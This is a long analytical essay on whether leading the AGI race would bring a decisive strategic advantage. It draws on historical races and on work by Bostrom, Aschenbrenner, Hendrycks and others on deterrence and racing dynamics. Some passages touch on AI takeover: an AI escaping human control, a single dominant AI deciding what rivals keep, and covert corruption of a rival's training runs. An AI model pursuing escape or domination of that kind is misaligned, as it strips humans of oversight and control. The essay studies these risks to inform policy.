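Some people still wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the plutonium bomb, both supported preventive war at times, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts. Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted a world government. Von Neumann is said to have favoured a surprise attack, although *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern,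 credits him with an ultimatum that the Soviet Union submit to inspections or face destruction.

Readers of Gwern's essay argued about whether such an ultimatum could have worked. One objected that, for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous, the United States would have needed inspectors in every research institution of every possible rival, including its allies, and would have had to destroy anyone who refused. Gwern replied that inspectors could have watched a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore and the enormous amounts of electricity needed to separate uranium-235. Another reader thought Stalin would have called the bluff, because the Americans had few bombs and might not have been able to deliver them.

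The American government tried a peaceful alternative in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activities, from mines to weapons. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it objected to inspections and to losing its veto in a United Nations where its opponents could outvote it. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

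The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the same steps in the opposite order. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped trying to build a bomb while the United States still had its own. That was a poor offer to a country that already knew much of the design and expected to have a bomb within years. A follower in an AGI race might refuse a similar offer for the same reason.

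The physicist Niels Bohr suggested approaching the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb. Roosevelt liked the idea, but Churchill rejected it. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, the West had little to lose, since Soviet spies already had the secrets Bohr wanted to share. We can't tell whether Stalin would have accepted.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

One explanation is that the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, so nine bombs that reached Soviet cities and did the same damage would have killed well over a million. The Soviet Union had just fought on through a war that killed roughly 27 million of its people. A threat to use nine bombs might not have made Stalin surrender.

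A shortage of bombs does not fully explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, according to the Department of Energy, while the Soviet Union had a few dozen. By then, however, an American attack risked nuclear retaliation against U.S. allies and forces abroad.

A second explanation is moral and political restraint. A preventive war would have meant killing hundreds of thousands of civilians in a country that had been an ally until 1945 and had not attacked the United States. Americans were tired of war, and their armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through on the ground or threatening Moscow with the bomb.

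The Soviet army was another obstacle, because it could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in reply to an atomic attack. A reader commenting on Grace's page about Bostrom's book suggested that losing a few cities would only have given Stalin a reason to invade.

Of these explanations, the shortage of bombs probably applies least well to AGI. Each new bomb required more uranium or plutonium, whereas a project that has just trained an AI model can run many copies of it on the chips it used for training. But robots, weapons and factories would still be scarce, so the leader might have few ways to apply force.

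Restraint depends on who controls the AI and what they can do with it. Truman had to choose between mass killing and waiting. A government might find it much easier to act if AI allowed it to disable a rival's data centres or weapons without killing many people. A project's leaders might also face less public opposition than a president would, especially if few people knew what they were doing.

The rival's military strength is the part of the comparison with the early nuclear race that applies most directly to AGI. China has nuclear weapons, which protect it better than the Soviet army protected Stalin, and it would not need AGI to use them. An American project with better AI would therefore face a more dangerous rival than Truman did, unless its AI could overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

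### HMS Dreadnought

Britain had the world's largest navy when it launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. The ship carried ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship obsolete, which hurt Britain most because it had more of them than any other country. Germany could not have matched Britain's old fleet for many years, but it was only a few ships behind in the new type.

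Britain did start with a lead, since Dreadnought entered service almost three years before the first German equivalent, and Britain still had more such ships than Germany in 1914. Britain also had little choice but to build the ship, because the United States and Japan were already planning battleships with many heavy guns. If Britain had held back to protect its old fleet, another country would probably have made that fleet obsolete.

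A leading AI project could find itself in the same position if it discovered a method that made years of accumulated data and software nearly worthless. It would gain a lead in the new method but lose its larger advantage in the old one. If rivals learned the method quickly, the project could end up with a smaller lead than before.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket in October to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States did not successfully test an ICBM until November 1958, according to Belfield's timeline. In the meantime, an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap".

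The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. A force that size might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, preventing retaliation. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

In 1961, new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs at one site. The United States had about 40. The Soviet government had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up, so the United States had spent three years racing to close a gap that did not exist. Belfield estimates that this brought the American build-up forward by around five years. The build-up continued even after the US government learned that it was ahead.

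The Americans were right that the Soviet Union had tested the missile first, but they wrongly inferred that it would soon have hundreds. A first test shows that a technology works, but not how much of it a country is making or intends to make. The American government likewise could not tell from an impressive Chinese AI model alone whether China was racing to superintelligence.

Belfield describes a similar mistake about bombers. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union produced only 93 of the model that had caused the most concern. Intelligence agencies also sometimes underestimated the Soviet Union. They had expected it to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

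### The space race

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit four months before the first American satellite. In April 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first human in orbit, ten months before the first American. But the United States landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, and the Soviet Union never landed anyone there.

The early Soviet lead came largely from one rocket, designed to carry a heavy nuclear warhead. It could lift a satellite or a small capsule with a person inside, but it was far too weak for a Moon landing. Both countries had to build a much bigger rocket, and the Soviet Union had no great head start on that. President Kennedy chose the Moon as the goal in 1961, and Apollo's budget, like the Manhattan Project's, reached about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. The Soviet government did not commit to a landing until 1964, and its Moon rocket failed in all four test flights.

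The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit but lost the race to land people on the Moon, which required different equipment and much more money. Similarly, the first project to reach AGI might not be the first to reach superintelligence if the last stage depends on far more chips or a new method. The comparison would fail if AGI itself did most of the remaining work, because Sputnik could not help Soviet engineers design a Moon rocket.

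### How long the leads lasted

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares six technologies that the superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons. The lags are approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months |
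| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month |
| ICBM | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months |

Several of these figures depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb fits the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, of 1955. Counting the Soviet bomb of 1953, which got most of its power from fission, would cut the lag to nine months. The one-month lag in human spaceflight compares Gagarin's orbit with a short American flight that did not reach orbit. For the ICBM, even which country came first depends on the definition, since the Soviet Union had the first successful test.

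The table also shows only the nearest follower. After the first American atomic bomb, Britain needed seven years to build its own, France 15 and China 19. The Soviet Union, the other superpower, was able to follow within a few years with an excellent spy network and a government willing to make almost any sacrifice.

Bostrom concludes that the leader among such projects is typically a few months to a few years ahead, which is long enough to finish a fast takeoff alone but not a slow one. He doubts that this lead can shrink to nothing, even if rivals watch each other closely, because a project that chose the worse approach may need many months to switch to the better one.

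In a takeoff of intermediate length, two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and one can still finish well before the other. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the first of those two points. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

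Recent AI progress weakens the first part of this argument. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have often been only weeks apart on public measures, a gap close to the shortest lags in the table. If two projects start two-month takeoffs three weeks apart, the takeoffs will overlap for more than five weeks. The American lead over China fits the lags in the table better.

The atomic bomb also shows that a long lead is not enough. The United States had a weapon that could destroy a city 49 months before the Soviet Union did, the second-longest lead in the table, and still did not gain control over the Soviet Union. The lead in Bostrom's example is much shorter, so his conclusion depends on superintelligence being able to do something in that time that a few dozen bombs could not.

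Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison to AI, because they need no new factories. British intelligence knew of two central ideas of modern cryptography from the early 1970s, and secrecy alone preserved its lead until academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. But few people were looking for those ideas, whereas thousands of researchers at competing companies are looking for better ways to train AI.

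### Whether most technologies are races

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers gave no country lasting control over the others. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies. If AI is only as important as electricity, Alexander argues, a country that falls behind can copy the technology and catch up.

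Alexander considers nuclear weapons an exception because a country either has them or does not. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly worse planes, but when it invented the atomic bomb, they had nothing similar. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind still has AI, though it is worse. He thinks AI would resemble the atomic bomb only in a very fast takeoff, where a project crosses a threshold and is far ahead of everyone else by the next morning.

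In that case, Alexander expects the winner to lose control, because nobody would have time to test the AI at one level of capability before it had passed many more. He therefore thinks advocates of racing are inconsistent if they call AI an ordinary technology when discussing its dangers but a decisive one when arguing against a slowdown. Even if the winner kept control, he doubts that second place would be so bad, because there would be enough wealth for everybody to live extremely well, provided the winner was not a sadist. But everyone else's future would then depend on the winner's decency, and many governments would consider that a good reason to race.

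Alexander's examples also understate how much a temporary lead can matter. America led the world in car manufacturing for roughly the first half of the twentieth century, including both world wars. In the second, American forces relied on trucks, while the German army still depended heavily on horses. But Germany also had less industry and very little oil, so an earlier start in making cars would not have closed the gap.

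The contrast between bombs and bombers is also less sharp than it looks. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, which gave it far less power than the 841 it had in 1952. Ord adds that the bomb was a sudden jump in explosive power per kilogram but not per dollar, since an additional plutonium bomb probably cost more than TNT with the same explosive power. AI could likewise cross a threshold on one measure while improving gradually on others that matter just as much.

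AI could also fall somewhere between electricity and an overnight explosion. In the slower takeoffs that Kokotajlo and Sytsma describe, a lead grows over years and can still become very large. Alexander's argument works well against people who treat AI as an ordinary product and still insist on being first, but it does not rule out these intermediate cases.

### A lead without a plan

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern accepts that the United States might well reach AGI a year or two before China, but asks what it would do next. Once China saw that AGI was possible, it would start its own crash programme and could copy or steal much of the American work. The United States would be the only country with millions of AGIs for perhaps a year.

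A country with a year's lead over China in AGI could hack Chinese AI projects, seek a ban on rival AGIs and enforce it with air strikes, or share its technology in return for an agreement. It could also do nothing and enjoy very fast economic growth until China caught up. Gwern asks advocates of racing which of these they expect, and why a government would choose it over something easier.

Gwern's main example is the American atomic monopoly. Germany had been defeated by the time America had the bomb, so the original reason for the race was gone. The test and the bombings then gave every other power a reason to get a bomb of its own. An early attack on Moscow could in theory have preserved the monopoly, but the American government was never going to order one. Gwern concludes that the United States would have been better off not putting itself in that position.

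Some advocates have a plan. Amodei wants democracies to gain military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits, which combines Gwern's options of pressure and sharing. The plan still needs a government willing to carry it out under pressure, perhaps after an election has brought in new leaders. Gwern rejects the reply that AGI will think of a plan, because the best one it could find may be one that people have already refused to carry out.

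The objection is strongest if the leader's AI improves slowly during the one-year lead. If the AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in that time, new options might appear that nobody can list today, including ways to disable a rival without a war. A vague plan might then be enough. But the government would have to trust an AI it had little time to test, and it could not know in advance whether it would be willing to use the new options.

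### What the famous cases leave out

People remember these races because something dramatic happened in them, so they are not a fair sample of competition between states. Bostrom's table includes only technologies that both superpowers wanted badly and eventually built. It leaves out the Moon landing, where the lag is more than 57 years and still growing. Including failures would make the lags much longer, while including ordinary technologies might make them shorter, since companies sell those abroad.

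Belfield's cases have the opposite bias, because he picked races that turned out to be mistakes. One reader objected that he had barely discussed cases in which people judged a rival correctly or underestimated it. Belfield agreed that his examples don't show which kind of error is more common. He had meant them as a warning to check whether a rival is really racing. Another reader pointed out that the scientists of 1939 did not know how the German programme would end. Even a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first might have justified the project.

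None of these races involved a technology that could do research, and neither did the contests between airliners or search engines. Computers come closest, since engineers use them to design new computers, but until recently people had to do most of the thinking. The historical lags are therefore useful evidence about how far apart two determined rivals might be when they start a takeoff, but much weaker evidence about how far apart they would be at the end.

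If AI made research ten times faster, a five-month lead would allow about as much technical progress as America's four-year nuclear monopoly. Government decisions might not speed up nearly as much. The United States spent six months of its monopoly negotiating over the Baruch Plan alone, and in four years it found no way to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. A government with a five-month lead in AI would have to decide what to do with it in less time than those negotiations took.

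## Whether a technical lead becomes power over rivals

To gain power over rivals, the owner of a better AI model has to turn it into something they fear or need, such as a new weapon, a way into their computers or a much larger economy. To dominate a country like China, the owner would also have to overcome that country's nuclear weapons. And someone with the authority to act would have to decide to do so while the lead lasted.

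These steps take very different lengths of time. Nobody has measured them for advanced AI, so the ranges below are rough guesses.

| Step | If it goes quickly | If it goes slowly | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into important networks | Days | Months | Good security, systems kept off the internet |
| Design and test a new weapon | Months | Years | Physical experiments, failed tests |
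| Build it in large numbers | About a year | A decade | Factories, materials, electricity |
| Reorganise armed forces around it | Months | Decades | Training, old equipment, habit |
| Decide to use it | Days | Never | Law, voters, allies, fear of retaliation |

An AI could also improve a government's strategy within days. But commanders would have to trust its advice, and the government would still need forces to carry it out.

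A technical lead does not disappear just because turning it into power takes a long time. Suppose two countries both need 24 months to turn a certain level of AI into a large stock of some new weapon, and one of them starts six months late. The leader has the weapon in month 24 and the follower in month 30, so the leader has it alone for six months. But by month 24 the follower has had two years to copy the design, prepare a defence or attack first. If the follower builds faster and needs only 16 months, it has the weapon in month 22, before the leader.

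### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that superintelligence would quickly become military power. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers of troops, tanks or guns. But the coalition's technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

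Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks a few months might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader could have substantially superhuman AI while its rival had roughly human-level AI.

The estimate of one to three years depends on how much faster research becomes. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, at which a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. To match that, a one-year lead would need a speed-up of 20 to 30 times, and a six-month lead, close to America's lead over China on several measures in 2026, would need 40 to 60 times. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about two times, and that was for progress in AI, which needs fewer physical tests than progress in weapons. Faster progress can also shorten the lead itself, as measured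 in months, as Kokotajlo found when he corrected his own argument.

The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the time it takes to build and deploy weapons. The coalition already had its weapons and trained crews, but it still spent more than five months assembling its forces and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground attack. A project that was 20 years ahead only in weapon design would have to build the weapons and train crews before it could do any of this. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein still stayed in power for another 12 years.

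Mateusz argues that being much stronger than an opponent has often not been enough to impose one's will. His examples are the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq is a debatable example because the United States did remove Saddam in 2003, though it could not control what followed. Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. Industrial countries could easily conquer the island, but they have little reason to do so and would consider the killing unacceptable. The power a lead provides therefore depends partly on what the leader is willing to do.

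### Hacking needs no factory

Hacking is probably the quickest way to turn a better model into power, because the model can start work as soon as it is ready. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and the models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

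These results support Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI would become very good at hacking. They are much weaker evidence that it could shut down an army. Nobody was defending the simulated network, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Armed forces can also keep their most important systems off the internet. *Against racing to AGI* points out that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars involving states with leading hackers. But those states did not have models like these, so their experience may be a poor guide to the next few years.

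Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws, and followers gain similar abilities within months. In June, the institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. A leader would have about that long to exploit its advantage. Its most useful target might be a rival's AI project, since deleting the rival's models or quietly corrupting their training would extend the lead.

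### Factories, armies and habits

Other kinds of military power take longer to develop. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies electricity as an example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and works best when other technologies change along with it. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

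Armed forces were slow to take up electricity too. Engineers developed the dynamo and the steam turbine generator in the 1870s and 1880s. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses, including radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and systems for aiming guns, kept spreading between the wars. Electricity also made industry more productive, so countries could make more weapons of every kind.

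According to Ding and Dafoe, the countries that gain most from a technology like electricity are those with the skilled workers, companies and infrastructure to use it widely. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it could not take full advantage of electricity because its electrical industry was weak. Its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

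This history is evidence against a sudden victory for whoever has the best model. But Ding and Dafoe also reject the idea that general-purpose technologies spread so easily that laggards always catch up. A country that used AI throughout its economy could build a long military lead, and it might not be the country that reached AGI first. Aschenbrenner himself notes that China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

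Unlike electricity, AI might be able to work out how to redesign a factory. If it could also run the factory and build the next one, changes that took decades with electricity might take years. Aschenbrenner expects robots to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Even at that rate, growth would be a slow route to power. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the faster one would need about ten years to become ten times as large as the other.

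Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They reject the view that superintelligence would simply remove the obstacles to such change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that technologies take decades to go from invention to wide use in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Weapons are one such field, since a faulty weapon can kill its users or start a war by accident.

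But governments at war accept risks that a hospital would not. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after it first tested one. It needed only a few aircraft and crews, and did not have to reorganise its air force. So the argument of Kapoor and colleagues applies better to the gradual use of AI throughout an economy or an army than to a single powerful weapon, or to an AI that a small group can use for hacking without asking anyone else to change how they work.

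### Getting past nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could allow a country to disarm a nuclear rival before it could retaliate. Better sensors might find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and huge numbers of mouse-sized drones might sabotage its weapons. Robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 percent of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped.

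A 99 percent success rate is much less comforting against nuclear weapons. Suppose a surprise attack disables 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, and missile defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining 30. The chance that at least one gets through is still 26 percent. If the defences have a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, the risk falls to 0.3 percent. Defences that reliable might require the enormous stock of interceptors Aschenbrenner describes, and the factories to make them. If so, the leader would have to give up much of the speed that makes a short lead seem decisive.

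In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks. Tiny drones sent to attack missile launchers would probably miss some of them, which could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. The leader's government could not rehearse the whole attack on the real target, so it would have to rely on a plan that had never been fully tested.

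*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome even nuclear deterrence, from "subnuclear dominance", an advantage in conflicts short of nuclear war. A country facing subnuclear dominance might still lose conventional wars, allies and influence, even though its rival could not safely threaten its survival.

The search for a disarming strike is also dangerous in itself. *Against racing to AGI* explains that a government has reason to put its weapons on higher alert if it merely believes its rival can find its submarines. Higher alert leaves it less time to recognise a false alarm.

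### Who decides to use the advantage

A government with the means to disarm a rival might still choose not to. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a country get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while risking or giving up almost nothing. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, a confrontation with China might put some American cities at risk or divert resources from very fast economic growth. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

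A company faces a further obstacle because it depends on the country where it works. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. A government can stop a leading company from using its lead as it likes, at least while the company's staff and data centres are within reach. It could also help the company turn its lead into power faster by taking over the project, paying for factories and waiving rules that would delay them.

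Under Aschenbrenner's own plan, the United States would offer China a deal rather than conquer it, once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. If the United States kept its word, China could come second and still keep its government and territory and become much richer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no second place.

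But China would have to trust a country that no longer had much reason to fear it. Delaney suggests that American developers could make the promise more credible by training their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to accept this constraint. China would also need a way to check that the AI actually had the rule.

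### What rivals do in the meantime

Rivals can act before the leader finishes by pooling their chips and engineers, refusing to sell the leader parts it needs, or stealing its model. If these measures fail, rivals can sabotage the project or go to war.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons the race is dangerous. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first, including against the other side's data centres, before either side has missile defences or drone swarms that put it permanently ahead.

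Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-author Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Under their proposal, each major power would warn that it would sabotage any project about to give a rival control. It might begin by secretly interfering with a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and use missiles only as a last resort. Since every power could expect this response, none would try to gain control.

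*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) begins its case for this plan by arguing that states could easily disrupt AI development today. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja say states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anybody adopts their plan. They therefore want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, agree on milder responses to try first, and let others inspect their data centres.

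### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

A government can usually see nuclear missiles coming and tell who fired them. Judging a rival's AI may be much harder, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The rival could hide its data centres or spread the work over many small ones, and even a government that can see a data centre can't tell from that what its models can do. While only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a foreign intelligence service would have needed good sources inside the company to judge it.

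It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A project can add a few more chips each month and make each training run slightly larger, without taking any single step that seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting the threshold at a huge fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI without people. They expect such a fleet to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks it might need only days or weeks.

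AI took over more of the research at leading companies in 2026, but people still directed it. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a project had crossed the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive is enough, and no rival has tested that threat by bringing down the power grid.

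But the same American threat makes sabotage riskier. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could credibly threaten a major cyberattack on American data centres if carrying it out might start a nuclear war. The attack might also fail to do lasting damage, since the United States could rebuild the data centres or move the training elsewhere.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different problem. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about the most it could lose by ignoring the threat, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that carried on would still have to spend a lot on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and that carrying on would give others time and reason to respond more strongly. That could deter a cautious government,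 but the threat then depends on the risk of a wider conflict, which the plan is supposed to reduce.

Sabotage would not stop people from finding better algorithms or making better chips. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that this kind of deterrence will be temporary. A project could eventually reach the same capabilities with much smaller data centres, which would be harder to find and destroy.

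Delaney estimates how likely such threats or attacks are to delay American AI by at least six months. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out effective sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but even a one-in-four chance matters a great deal for a leader only about six months ahead, because the delay could use up its lead.

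The proposal also conflicts with efforts to prevent theft. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want laboratories to avoid the highest level of security, so that rivals could see the laboratories' work and disrupt it without missiles. But this would also make the models easier to steal.

### How likely a decisive advantage is

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing think, because it would probably take a large lead, which rivals could shrink by theft and sabotage. An intelligence explosion might produce such a lead very quickly, but they argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. In their view, these points are not conclusive and lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly.

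The paper uses a simple game to show how this affects a country's choice. The table gives one country's payoffs. In the version that favours racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. The paper lowers the 4 because winning may not bring domination, and the 2 because of the risks of a race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

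The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The argument for restraint therefore also depends on the paper's claim that a rival is less likely to race against a country that holds back. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, racing is worth 1, and holding back is worth more as long as the rival responds to it by racing less than two-thirds of the time. The payoffs are only illustrations, but they show that doubts about a decisive advantage are not enough by themselves to make restraint the better choice.

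### One dominant AI or many

If the leader completed every step, one AI would dominate, and that AI, or the people controlling it, would decide what rivals could keep. A rival company might still own data centres and patents, but only for as long as the winner respected its property. If the leader failed to complete the steps in time, there would probably be several AIs of similar strength, competing and trading with one another. The second-placed project might lose customers and bargaining power, but it would still have an income, some influence and a chance to lead later.

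A world with several strong AIs could still turn into a world with one. The leader might grow slightly faster than the others for years until it could overpower them, with no single moment when it clearly won. The others could try to prevent this by allying against it, as weaker states have often done against the strongest.

Suppose three followers are two, three and four months behind the leader, strength is proportional to capability, and allies can add their strength together. If capability doubles every year, the three followers together are about 2.5 times as strong as the leader. If it doubles every month, together they have less than half the leader's strength. They match the leader if the doubling time is a little under two months.

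Real allies would do worse than this. They might distrust each other, and the leader could offer one of them a share of its gains for staying out. If progress were very fast, they would also have only weeks to notice the danger and agree on a response. But a project that cannot win the race may still have good reason to stay close behind. A smaller gap gives the leader less time to disarm its rivals and lets the follower add more strength to a coalition.

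Better computer security also makes a single dominant AI less likely. An AI that had escaped human control would have a harder time breaking into other laboratories, but a leader with a well-controlled AI would also be prevented from shutting down a reckless rival.

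## What believing in a decisive prize does to the competitors

The belief that only first place counts can change what projects do even if it is false. A project that holds this belief sees each month of safety testing as a month in which a rival might take everything, so it has a reason to skip tests it would otherwise run. Its rivals then have to respond to that haste, whether or not they share the belief. The race against a German bomb and the American rush to close the missile gap both rested on mistakes about a rival, and both continued after the mistakes were discovered.

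### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this effect. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

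A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Claiming that there is no second place means setting e to 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. Enmity includes dislike of the winner as well as the loss of the prize, so a company that expected to earn plenty in second place could still have a high e if it thought the winner would misuse its AI.

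The value of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, the largest possible advantage in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

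se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams and both µ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety, but with five teams the same reduction still leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

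| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With the importance of capability (µ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

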